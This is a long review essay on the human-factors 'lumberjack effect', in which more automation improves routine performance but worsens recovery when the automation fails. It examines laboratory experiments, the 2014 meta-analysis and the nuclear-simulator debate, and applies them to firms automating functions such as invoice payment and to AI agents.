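# The lumberjack effect: routine gains and failure costs when organizations automate whole functions

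## What the lumberjack effect claims and how it might apply to firms

The lumberjack effect is a claim from human factors research, the field that studies how people work with machines. The claim is that the more of a task automation does, the better people and automation perform together while the automation works, and the worse people perform when it fails. Researchers call performance while the automation works "routine performance." "Return-to-manual performance" is how well people do a task themselves after the automation that had been doing it fails. The effect's name comes from a saying about trees in a forest, "the higher they are, the farther they fall."

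Most of the research behind the lumberjack effect concerns individual operators, such as a pilot or a plant operator. The same effect may or may not occur when a company hands its invoice payments or crew scheduling to software. Researchers coined nearly all of the relevant terms with a single operator in mind, so applying them to companies takes some care.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The concern behind the lumberjack effect is older than the term. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who automate a plant to get rid of an unreliable operator may end up depending on that operator more. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, which in practice means watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

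Both jobs are harder than they look. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when taking over, even though a malfunctioning plant takes more skill than usual to control. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

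Experiments on attention had shown that even motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

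This argument drew on scattered studies and knowledge of real plants, and it mostly compared automated work with manual work. The lumberjack effect turns it into a graded prediction that each increase in automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at taking over when the automation fails. Testing this prediction requires a way to tell which of two systems is more automated.

### Stages, levels and degree of automation

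*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that automation can do into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can be automated to any level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, an office that pays a company's suppliers might buy its software one function at a time. The software might first flag invoices that need attention, later match them with purchase orders and delivery notes, then recommend whether to pay, and finally make the payments.

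| Stage | Invoice software | At a low level | At a high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Flags invoices | Lists every new invoice, urgent ones first | Shows the clerk only the few that look odd |
| Analysing it | Matches invoices | Puts invoice and purchase order side by side | Reports "match" or "no match" and nothing else |
| Selecting an action | Recommends payment | Offers a choice of pay, hold or query | Settles on one of them |
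| Carrying it out | Pays | Fills in the transfer for the clerk to send | Sends the money |

The same grid applies to a cockpit. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) gave the example of an aid for avoiding mid-air collisions. At a low level, it displays all nearby aircraft, or suggests that the pilot climb or turn left. At a high level, it displays only the most threatening aircraft, or orders a climb.

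The degree of automation combines stage and level. One system has a higher degree than another if it has a higher level at the same stage, a later stage at the same level, or both a later stage and a higher level. These rules only rank systems. Software that recommends payments has a higher degree of automation than software that only matches invoices, but the rules can't measure how much higher.

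The ranking fails when one firm automates a later stage and the other automates at a higher level. Suppose software in one office does all the matching by itself and reports only the result, and a clerk decides what to do. In a second office, the software only lays the documents side by side, then offers the clerk a choice of pay, hold or query. The first office automates an early stage at a high level, the second a late stage at a low level. To rank them, one would have to know how many steps up in level equal one step along in stage, and nobody has established this. So the lumberjack effect can't be used to predict which office will cope better with an outage. Pairs like this are probably common among real companies, so it is riskier than it sounds to say that one firm has automated more than another.

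### How reliable automation could spoil a takeover

The usual explanation of the effect is complacency, which means checking automation less than its actual reliability warrants. A clerk whose software has recommended the right payment for eight months stops opening the purchase orders. Some reduction in checking is rational, since checking takes time and finds few errors. Calling the clerk complacent therefore requires knowing how reliable the software is, and few clerks or managers know that.

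Less checking lowers situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of a process and its automation, and what will happen next. Slides from the US National Academies split it into perception, understanding and prediction. People who have stopped looking miss the fault, or follow the software's advice without checking the data behind it, a habit known as automation bias. People who look but no longer understand what the automation is doing step in late, wrongly or not at all. Wickens adds that people remember what they decided themselves better than what they watched. If the payment software stops on the last working day of the month, a clerk who chose each payment has a fair idea of which suppliers have been paid and which are in dispute, while a clerk who watched the software choose has to find out.

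The evidence for the middle of this chain is weaker than its plausibility suggests. Wickens, whose main support for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis, describes the loss of situation awareness found there as weak, though statistically significant, and warns that correlation does not establish cause. Jamieson and Skraaning have a broader doubt, agreeing with the researcher David Kaber that models built on stages and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The chain is best read as a hypothesis about why takeovers go badly, which is a separate question from whether they do.

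Skill loss is a second, slower route to the same result. Wickens lists it separately from failures to notice and to understand, and gives the example of forgetting long division by the time the calculator stops working. In one experiment that Wickens describes, volunteers steering a simulated robot arm practised for several hours with faultless automation, completed six clean trials, and met a failure on the seventh. That is enough time for attention to slacken but hardly enough for a skill to decay, so experiments like this test the faster route and provide little evidence about skill loss.

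The remedies differ as well. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes an expert who has not followed the current situation, a reviewer who defers to the software, and a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. An hour with the open files may be enough to catch the expert up, but it won't help a reviewer who can no longer do the job.

### From one operator to a firm

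A firm automates functions, meaning continuing pieces of its work such as paying claims or scheduling crews. Routine performance and return-to-manual performance can be defined for a function with little trouble. In an office that pays invoices, routine performance is the share paid correctly and on time while the software runs. Return-to-manual performance is how many invoices the office can pay, how accurately and how soon, once the software has stopped. Degree of automation also applies, provided one compares versions of a single function rather than scoring the whole company.

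Situation awareness is harder to apply to firms because it is spread across many people. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors* for findings that might apply to office processes. They observed that the tasks in this research typically involve physical control, often in emergencies, and they ended with questions for future studies, grouped by role: the people who work in a process, the manager who oversees it and the developers who automate it. In the invoice office, the clerk knows the suppliers, the manager sees the monthly totals and the developer knows the matching rules. Each may know their own part well, but none may be able to say what happened to a half-finished payment run. Vu and colleagues also point out that division of labour hides the whole process from the people in it even without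 automation, so automation may not be the only reason staff struggle to understand a process after an outage.

Complacency also takes a different form in a firm, where it looks less like an operator's lapse of attention and more like a decision to fund fewer spot checks, fewer trained staff and less practice than the software's record justifies. But a firm that cuts these reserves is not necessarily complacent. In the model that Gan and Gan propose, managers fully foresee the loss of skill and accept it because maintaining the skill costs more than it seems to be worth.

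The biggest difference appears when software runs the whole function with a high degree of automation. Often nobody is watching, so there is no operator whose awareness could decline from checking less. When the software fails, the firm pulls people off other work who were never following the payment run. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, often leave a person partly involved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to the users who must approve an agent's actions. These users click through one request after another until they stop reading closely, while the agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them.

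Who bears the consequences seems to depend on how far the automation goes. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which maps the risks of AI agents at work, traces 83.5 percent of its operational-failure risks and 90.9 percent of its financial-loss risks to agents that take over a task entirely. When agents only assist, the risks fall mainly on the worker, who may gradually lose professional judgment. The percentages are shares of the risk scenarios the paper collected, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

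Staff at a firm often have more time than pilots to take over when automation fails, though this varies between firms. Bainbridge advised that a plant that can stop cheaply should be stopped automatically, and she thought people were impressive problem solvers when they were not rushed. An invoice office can usually hold its payments for a day while staff work out what has happened, but an airline cannot pause its crew schedule in the same way. If takeovers go badly because staff have lost awareness of the work, the lumberjack effect should be mild in functions that a firm can pause and severe in those it cannot.

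### Skill, people and knowledge of the automation

In an outage, a firm needs fallback capacity, meaning the trained people, tools and procedures to run a function without its automation. It can lose the human part of this capacity in three ways.

When a firm automates a function, its employees can lose the skill to do the work themselves. For example, clerks who still work there but have not matched an invoice by hand for two years are slow and make mistakes.

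A firm can also have too few trained people left. If forty clerks once paid the invoices and four remain, those four will not clear the month's backlog, however skilled they are. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that firms that replace staff with AI may keep up their output while losing the capacity to recover, partly because they stop hiring the beginners who would have become experts. The paper is a conceptual synthesis and does not measure how often this occurs. Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983, when automated plants relied on monitoring by former manual operators, whose skills the next generation could not be expected to have. Switching the software off does not bring the people back. *AI Debris* (2026), on what remains after organizations remove failed AI systems, warns of a shortage of skilled staff and of lost confidence in human judgment.

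Finally, a firm can lose its knowledge of what the automation does. Over the years, someone adds a rule to pay one supplier in two parts, and another to hold a certain kind of invoice until it clears customs. The rules stay in the software after the people who asked for them leave. A clerk who takes over may then match invoices flawlessly and still pay the wrong amounts. A closely related problem occurs with robotic process automation, software that imitates a clerk's work on screen. Mirispelakotuwa, in *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss*, defines process knowledge loss as the loss of what employees need to know to do a task without the automation. AI agents may make the problem worse because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, it can be impossible in practice to find out why an agent changed its plan.

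Only the loss of skill closely resembles anything researchers measure in the laboratory, and the resemblance is imperfect because the experiments are so short. In an experiment, one trained participant stays at each desk until the automation fails, nobody resigns or retires, and the experimenter knows exactly what the automation does. Laboratory results can therefore inform a guess about how well a practised clerk will perform after an outage, but not about whether there will be enough clerks.

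### Worse recovery and total risk

The lumberjack effect is the claim that people recover worse from an automation failure when the automation had been doing more of the work. This does not imply that more automation leaves a firm worse off overall, because total risk also depends on how often the automation fails, how much harm each failure does and how many everyday errors the automation prevents. A firm that has a tenth as many outages but takes twice as long to recover from each may well be better off.

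In Gan and Gan's model, a better automated checker can leave an organization far worse at catching errors when the checker fails, yet still lower its expected costs. In their numerical illustration, an organization with a mediocre checker catches 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With a much better checker, the organization catches 99.3 percent while the checker works, but it gives up routine practice and catches only 21.5 percent at the first failure. Even so, the better checker lowers the organization's minimum expected cost of errors and upkeep. These figures come from assumed inputs and don't show how common such cases are. But because such a case is possible, evidence that a firm recovers badly when automation fails is not enough to settle whether it should have automated.

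## Pooled laboratory experiments and the 2014 meta-analysis

The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens and three other researchers, which combined the results of 18 earlier experiments. Most of the experiments gave students a simulated task, such as process control or air traffic control, and varied how much of it the automation did. In experiments like these, researchers decide who gets which automation, so they can show that more automation makes people worse at recovering when it fails. They can rarely show this with records from real companies, because firms that automate heavily also differ from other firms in many ways.

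The pooled figures are hard to interpret without knowing what went into them, so it helps to begin with a single experiment.

### Faults in a simulated space capsule

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within range by itself. Occasionally a part failed, such as a valve that leaked or stuck open, and an alarm came on. The student then had to work out what was wrong, send the right repair order, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair. Meanwhile, the student had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

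After a day of training, the students worked through five blocks of 40 minutes, with six matched faults in each. One group of 14 worked by hand throughout. The other three groups, also of 14, worked by hand in the first block, with an automated aid in the next three, and by hand again in the fifth. Each of these groups had a different aid:

- The diagnosis aid named the fault and left the rest to the student.
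- The advice aid named the fault and listed the actions to take.
- The full aid named the fault, listed the actions and, once the student agreed, carried them out.

The aids improved students' performance while they worked. The groups initially diagnosed 81 to 87 percent of faults correctly. This rose to about 100 percent with any of the aids and 91 percent without one. The full aid helped most: students who had it settled on a diagnosis in 21 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for either of the other aids, even though all three supplied the same diagnosis. They were also better at keeping oxygen within its target range.

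The researchers measured return-to-manual performance by comparing the fifth block with the first. The groups did not differ in how many faults they diagnosed correctly, and diagnosis became faster overall, probably through practice. They differed only in how well they kept the oxygen in range. Students who had used the diagnosis aid or the advice aid improved considerably at this, while those who had used the full aid became slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues called this evidence weak. The difference was statistically significant when they combined the diagnosis and advice groups and compared them with the full-aid group.

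The likely reason is lack of practice. For two hours, the full aid had done all the hands-on control for its users, while the other students had kept doing it themselves during every repair. The usual explanations of the lumberjack effect, lapsed attention and lost situation awareness, had little chance to matter because the fifth block began after a short break, so nobody had to notice that the automation had failed or take over a half-finished job. If the same pattern holds in an invoice office, then after an outage, clerks who approve payments that the software then makes would still judge invoices well but struggle with the payment run.

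The experiment also included another kind of failure, in which each aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time at the end of the fourth block. Between 36 and 50 percent of the students followed it, depending on the aid, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. The differences between the aids were not significant, and students with the full aid followed the wrong diagnosis least often, so a higher degree of automation did not make this failure worse.

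### How the meta-analysts pooled the experiments

The meta-analysts searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They kept experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with manual work as 0, the least automated aid as 1, and so on. This ranking fails only when one condition automates a later stage and the other automates at a higher level, and none of the 18 experiments included that comparison.

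Next they ranked the outcomes, treating two conditions as tied unless the original researchers had found a statistically significant difference between them. A conventional meta-analysis averages the sizes of the differences, but the original papers rarely reported those sizes.

For each experiment, the meta-analysts then calculated Kendall's tau, a number that describes how closely two rankings agree. It runs from +1, when more automation always goes with a higher score, to −1, when more automation always goes with a lower one. To calculate it, one looks at every pair of conditions. Let B be the number of pairs in which the more automated condition did better, and W the number in which it did worse. Let P be the number of pairs that differ in automation, and Q the number that differ in performance. Then:

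tau = (B − W) / √(P × Q)

In the capsule experiment, for example, the three aids form three pairs, each differing in degree of automation, so P is 3. The diagnosis and advice groups tied on return-to-manual performance, which leaves two pairs that differ, so Q is 2. In both, the full-aid group was more automated and did worse, so W is 2 and B is 0. Tau is therefore −2 / √6, or about −.82, which matches the figure in the meta-analysis.

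The result also shows how crude the method is. Manzey and colleagues considered the loss weak, and it appeared on one of three measures, yet it entered the meta-analysis near the bottom of the scale.

Finally, the meta-analysts averaged the taus for each outcome and tested whether the average differed from zero. They gave every experiment equal weight, however many people took part.

### What the pooled figures show

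| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) | Results of the individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | .0005 | 12 better with more automation, 3 no effect, 1 worse |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .031 | 5 worse, 3 no clear effect, 1 better |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | .056 | 6 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 | 5 worse, 4 no effect, 2 better |

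The benefit to routine performance is well supported. It appeared in three quarters of the experiments that measured it, and an average benefit that large would very rarely occur by chance.

The evidence for worse recovery is thinner. Half of the 18 experiments did not measure return-to-manual performance, and only five of the nine that did found that it declined. The p-value of .031 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. This is defensible because the researchers had predicted a decline, but the more usual two-tailed test would give about .06, just above the conventional threshold of .05. The nine experiments are also not fully independent. Endsley or Kaber, who had both long studied the problem, took part in four of them, and at least three others used versions of the same space capsule.

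The evidence linking recovery to situation awareness is mixed. The meta-analysts pointed out that two experiments that found a strong trade-off between routine performance and recovery also found a marked loss of awareness. But in the experiment with the most negative tau for recovery, −1, the degree of automation had no effect on awareness.

Tau depends only on order, so none of these numbers measures how large the loss is. Suppose three invoice offices with increasingly automated software need 60, 65 and 70 minutes to resume payments after an outage, while three others, also in order of increasing automation, need an hour, a day and a month. If all the differences are statistically significant, tau is −1 in both cases. The average of −.34 means roughly that, of two conditions that differ in both automation and recovery, the more automated one recovers worse about two times out of three.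 A manager deciding how many trained clerks to keep would want to know how much worse, which the meta-analysis can't provide.

The coding could also have hidden real effects, because experiments with few participants often miss a true difference, and the meta-analysts recorded those results as ties. They acknowledged that they may have underestimated the trends for this reason. The true relationship could therefore be either stronger or weaker than −.34.

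### The step from analysing to choosing

Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Across these six, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. The meta-analysis concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the automation chooses for them, and attributed this to people's better memory for their own decisions. It advised designers who worry about recovery to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

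However, the −.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. One of the two is the capsule experiment, with a tau of −.82, and the other is an experiment on sleep loss from the same Berlin laboratory, with a tau of −1. Manzey and Onnasch worked on both experiments and on the meta-analysis. The results could still be correct, but no other laboratory had contributed to the figure.

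The capsule experiment also does not fit the supposed boundary between analysing information and selecting actions. The group with the diagnosis aid, which analysed information, recovered as well as the group with the advice aid, which selected actions. Recovery suffered only when the aid also carried the actions out.

The sleep-loss experiment can't settle the matter because it left out the advice aid. Its 32 students used either the diagnosis aid or the full aid, in one session by day and another at night after more than 20 hours awake. Students with the full aid had much more trouble going back to manual work at night than by day, while students with the diagnosis aid did not. With only two conditions, the experiment has one pair to compare, so one significant difference is enough to produce a tau of −1.

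These two experiments suggest that people recover worse when automation that does everything fails than when automation that only diagnoses fails. They don't show that the harm begins when software starts making recommendations. In the invoice office, the riskier step may be moving from software that recommends payments to software that makes them.

The two experiments also strongly influence the overall result. Without them, the average tau for return-to-manual performance weakens from −.34 across all nine experiments to about −.17 across the remaining seven, a correlation that chance could easily produce (one-tailed p of about .14). Removing strong results always weakens an average, so this is no reason to exclude them, but it shows that much of the support for worse recovery comes from one laboratory and one simulated task.

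Even on that task the results have varied. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, with essentially the same capsule, in which people recovered better after using the most automated aid. That aid waited a fixed time for the user to veto its plan, and people seem to have used the wait to check its diagnosis. The aids also differed in how much time pressure they created, so the result is hard to interpret. Still, it raises the possibility that recovery depends less on how much the automation does than on whether people have time to follow it.

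### Whether a medium degree of automation is best

In the 1990s several researchers argued for intermediate levels of automation as a compromise between manual work, which is slow, and full automation, which can harm recovery. Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which people used an expert system to make decisions and then had to manage without it. They took longer to decide than before, and the slowdown was greatest in a group whose system resembled the full aid in the capsule. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) recommended intermediate levels to make control systems work better and more safely. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by the same pair, tested a range of levels on a simulated control task.

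Their scale had ten levels, from manual control to full automation. According to the review *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, they found that performance was best at low to intermediate levels and that people at higher levels were less able to recover from failures. In one of the best arrangements, the person and the machine shared the monitoring, planning and search for options, and the person made the final decision.

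The meta-analysts disagreed that there was any such optimum, because each increase in automation seems to add some risk to recovery. In their view, there is no level up to which the benefits come without added risk. But Kendall's tau is poorly suited to testing this, because it detects steady rises and falls and misses a peak in the middle. Suppose people recover badly with a little automation, well with a medium amount, and equally badly with a lot. Of the three pairs of levels, recovery is better with more automation in one, worse in another and tied in the third, so tau is zero, just as it would be if automation made no difference.

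Something like this may have happened with the 1999 experiment. Its tau for return-to-manual performance is .025, almost zero, and the meta-analysts described its pattern of effects as complex. The meta-analysis therefore can't rule out that medium automation is sometimes best.

A firm could hardly act on the advice anyway. "Medium" is a position on a scale that researchers made for one kind of task. Degrees of automation can only be ranked, so the middle of one scale does not correspond to the middle of another. Someone would have to test the options for paying invoices separately from the options for scheduling crews.

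### Students, short sessions and expected failures

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. One used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts in realistic simulations of work such as flying or air traffic control. The meta-analysts found no sign that the kind of participant changed the trade-off, but with so few expert studies they could have missed a large difference. Researchers disagree about whether professionals show the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find it in a nuclear control-room simulator, but Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not tested it properly.

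Experienced clerks could be affected more or less than the students were. A clerk with ten years of practice has a better-established skill than a student can develop in an afternoon, and that skill may survive a long period of disuse. But clerks may rely on their aid for years, while students in the capsule experiment relied on theirs for two hours. The experiments were too short to show which effect is stronger.

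None of the 18 experiments gave participants practice with automation failures beforehand, though other research has found that such practice affects how people use automation. The results therefore describe people who have been told that the automation might fail but have not seen it fail. Many office workers are probably in a similar position, except at firms that rehearse outages.

The failures were also simple. For return-to-manual performance, the meta-analysts counted only complete breakdowns, after which people did the whole task by hand. Real software often fails in part, for instance by processing most invoices correctly but skipping those from one supplier. Someone then has to find out what work remains before doing it.

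### Experiments since 2014

Later laboratory tests have given mixed results. Loft (2023), *Automated decision aids*, found that people in a simulated air traffic control task detected conflicts between aircraft more accurately with an aid than without one when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong. This supports the general idea that automation improves performance when it works and worsens it when it fails. But the study compared having an aid with having none, so it does not show whether the harm from failures grows with the degree of automation.

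An experiment with simulated uncrewed vehicles varied the degree of automation over three levels and compared automation that worked with automation that failed. Both factors affected performance, but there was no significant interaction between them. If the lumberjack effect holds, there should be one, because extra automation should help when it works and hurt when it fails. The experiment may have been too small to detect the interaction, but its result doesn't support the effect.

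Wickens has also helped build computer models that predict how people will respond when automation fails. One model, for the task with the simulated robot arm described earlier, predicts that people look less often at the displays that would reveal a fault as the automation takes over more of the steering. Its predictions correlated at .97 with the performance of 36 highly trained participants, but that correlation is based on only three data points, one for each condition.

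Another model predicted how long people would take to detect and repair faults in the space capsule. Its predictions correlated at .99 with the detection times and .88 with the repair times. However, there were four conditions, two with a decision aid and two in which it was unexpectedly missing, so a model could correlate well just by predicting that people are slower without the aid. Both models reproduce the results using the proposed explanation, but this doesn't establish that the explanation is correct.

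*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test and one of the few to give the size of the loss. In it, 204 students, split into two groups of 102, controlled simulated air traffic. They had to find pairs of aircraft that would come too close and change the altitude of one. For one group, the automation highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided which would really conflict. For the other group, the automation resolved the conflicts itself. There were 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions. In both groups the automation missed the same six, which the students had to spot and resolve on their own.

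Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, a difference of .46 standard deviations. If response times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the more automated group would be slower than one from the other group about 63 percent of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

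This result supports only half of the lumberjack effect, because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well students detected conflicts while the automation worked. Their two systems differed in both choosing and carrying out the action, like the two aids in the sleep-loss experiment, so the result can't show which of these steps slowed people down. People who use automation that misses one conflict in five also learn to expect failures, so staff may take much longer to respond to software that fails once a year.

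The experiment also provides evidence on whether complacency explains poor takeovers. Every three minutes, the students rated their trust in the automation, their workload and their fatigue on ten-point scales. For each point by which students' trust exceeded their own average, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict, whereas complacency might be expected to make them do worse as trust rose. They were 1.75 times less likely to resolve one for each extra point of workload, and 1.40 times less likely for each extra point of fatigue. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may reflect a better sense of when the automation will fail. Trusting the automation is also different from neglecting to check it. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had found that rising trust slowed people down. The new one, with as many students using the same automation,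 did not reproduce this, so the link between trust and recovery remains unclear.

Eleven years after the 2014 meta-analysis appeared, Griffiths and colleagues still took their prediction about recovery from it. They add a measured delay of twelve seconds, which can be serious for two aircraft on converging paths but which nobody would notice in an invoice office.

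## Simulator studies with licensed professionals

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from students who had just learned the task. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning argued that such findings need not hold for complex work such as running a nuclear plant. They looked separately at the four experiments in the pool whose participants were not students and saw little sign of the effect.

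In simulator studies, researchers decide which automation each crew gets, as in a laboratory, but the crews are trained people doing something close to their real job. Licensed crews are scarce, so the experiments are small. Like the student experiments, they are also too short to show much about skill loss.

### A stuck valve in a simulated nuclear plant

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, a control room that runs on a computer model of a whole plant. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides on four such studies, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, date the experiment to 2002, at the Halden laboratory in Norway. The experiment was not originally meant to test the lumberjack effect.

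Eight crews of three used a computerized procedure system, software that helps operators work through plant procedures. Each crew worked once by hand and once at each of three increasing degrees of automation.

Each session began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system. For about 30 minutes the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that every relief valve had closed again. One relief valve stuck open, so the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step and the software could not continue. The remedy was to close a block valve, which shuts off the stuck one.

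The researchers then introduced a disturbance, such as a leak or a failed pump, during which the stuck valve could let coolant escape and the temperature drop quickly. An automatic reactor shutdown later exposed the fault again. Both times, the crew needed to close the block valve as soon as possible. The researchers randomly assigned four versions of the scenario, with different valves and disturbances, to the four conditions.

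| Outcome | Prediction for more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time after the fault | Slower | No significant change |
| Task performance after the fault | Worse | No significant change |
| Workload | Lower | No significant change |
| Situation awareness | Lower | Higher |
| Operators' ratings of working with the automation | None, though worse ratings would fit | Worse |

The rise in situation awareness was borderline significant when the researchers compared all four conditions (p = .05) and clearer when they tested for a steady upward trend (p = .01). Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to people who design complex systems.

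### Whether the automation failed

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections, and the most basic was that the automation never failed. A valve broke, but the procedure software worked as designed. In a proper test, they argued, the software would become unavailable or give wrong instructions. More automation might even help a crew deal with a broken valve, as long as the automation itself works.

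Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the broken valve did stop the automation. Whether the valve or the automation failed may hardly matter to the crew. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, observe that operators see any loss of the automation's support as a failure of the automation. Endsley, who otherwise sides with Wickens, also accepts that the fault resembled many real ones.

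The fault took away the software's help, so the experiment is relevant to real breakdowns. But the researchers were looking for crews to close a block valve, not to take over the procedure by hand. The experiment therefore tests how well crews handle a broken plant after using automation, which is not quite the same as return-to-manual performance.

The difference would matter in an invoice office too. Suppose the bank starts rejecting payments to one supplier, and the payment software halts. Finding out why the bank is rejecting them takes different skills from paying the invoices by hand, so a clerk could be good at one and bad at the other.

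### The awareness measure and the operators' ratings

The rise in awareness is the result most at odds with the lumberjack effect, and it depends on an unusual measure. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted how often these ratings agreed with experts' judgments.

Wickens and colleagues objected that knowing that a valve is important is different from knowing whether it is open, and that the ratings partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. Loft and Endsley largely agreed in commentaries published in 2024. Both criticized the timing of the questions, and Endsley pointed out that by the end of a scenario the operators might have worked out what had happened.

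Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of awareness is well validated for process control, and that stopping a simulation to ask questions can disrupt the work. The valve fault also kept recurring, so the operators did not have to recall one isolated event. The 2014 meta-analysis itself included indirect measures of awareness.

General knowledge alone can't explain the rise, because the same operators worked in all four conditions. The timing of the ratings is a more serious weakness, because a crew that spent twenty minutes looking for the fault could give the same ratings afterwards as a crew that found it at once. The result suggests that crews with more automation ended up with a better grasp of what had been important, but it doesn't show what they knew when the valve stuck.

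By contrast, the operators' own ratings were less favorable as automation increased. They reported poorer cooperation with the automation and more difficulty from being "out of the loop," meaning out of touch with what it was doing. The degree of automation accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the cooperation ratings and 20 percent in the out-of-the-loop ratings.

Wickens and colleagues complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down these ratings. Loft also took them seriously, since experts tend to know when a system might push them past their limits. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the lumberjack effect concerns performance rather than opinions, and that the operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar software.

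The ratings alone can't establish that recovery got worse. The crews' workload ratings did not rise, which suggests they weren't working harder to make up for highly automated procedures they found awkward. Complaints like these would still give a manager good reason to test how well staff cope without the software.

### What eight crews can show

With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. A standard test comparing each crew's results at two degrees of automation has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences. If the average difference were .46 times that standard deviation, roughly the relative size of the delay that Griffiths and colleagues found among students, the test would detect it about one time in five.

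Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that their experiment may have been too weak to detect effects on response time and task performance. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), they added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which by their calculation gave the analysis a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect. The results were still far from significant, with p-values of .78 for response time and .70 for task performance.

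This makes a large loss less likely. But a figure like 94 percent is calculated for an effect of an assumed size, and the chance of detecting a smaller effect is lower. Extra scenarios also can't replace extra crews if crews react differently to automation.

Another weakness is that the crews met a stuck valve in all four sessions. Endsley argued that they would hardly have been surprised after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the order of the conditions was random, and that the crews still varied widely in whether and how quickly they found the remedy. Random order keeps practice from systematically favouring one condition, but it doesn't make a repeated fault surprising again. Only each crew's first session involved a kind of fault it had not yet seen, so there are only about two such sessions for each degree of automation.

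Loft proposed a better way to analyse such results. A p-value of .78 can mean that there is no effect or that there are too few data to find one. Bayesian statistics can separate these possibilities with a number called the Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = (probability of the data if there is no effect) / (probability of the data if there is an effect)

Loft treats a Bayes factor above 3 as weak evidence and above 10 as strong evidence. Suppose that, of eight crews, four recover worse with more automation and four recover better. If automation makes no difference, and each crew is equally likely to go either way, the probability of this split is .27. If automation makes each crew recover worse with a probability of two in three, it is .17. The Bayes factor in favor of no difference is .27 / .17, or about 1.6, which is too low to count even as weak evidence. It would take 20 evenly split crews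 to pass 3, and 40 to pass 10.

A real analysis would also use the size of each crew's difference, which could provide more information from fewer crews. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that Bayesian methods depend on subjective assumptions about which effects are plausible, and the "two in three" above is one. But any claim that an experiment was large enough also depends on an assumed effect, and it is better to state the assumption openly.

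### Routine performance and other professional studies

As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only one side of the lumberjack effect, the claim that people recover worse from failures when more of the task is automated. That test is still informative, because the claim could be false whatever happens to routine performance.

An earlier experiment in the same research programme, at the French utility EDF, found that participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures in routine conditions, while their performance during failures, situation awareness and workload did not change. Jamieson and Skraaning give several reasons to interpret these results cautiously: the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the software.

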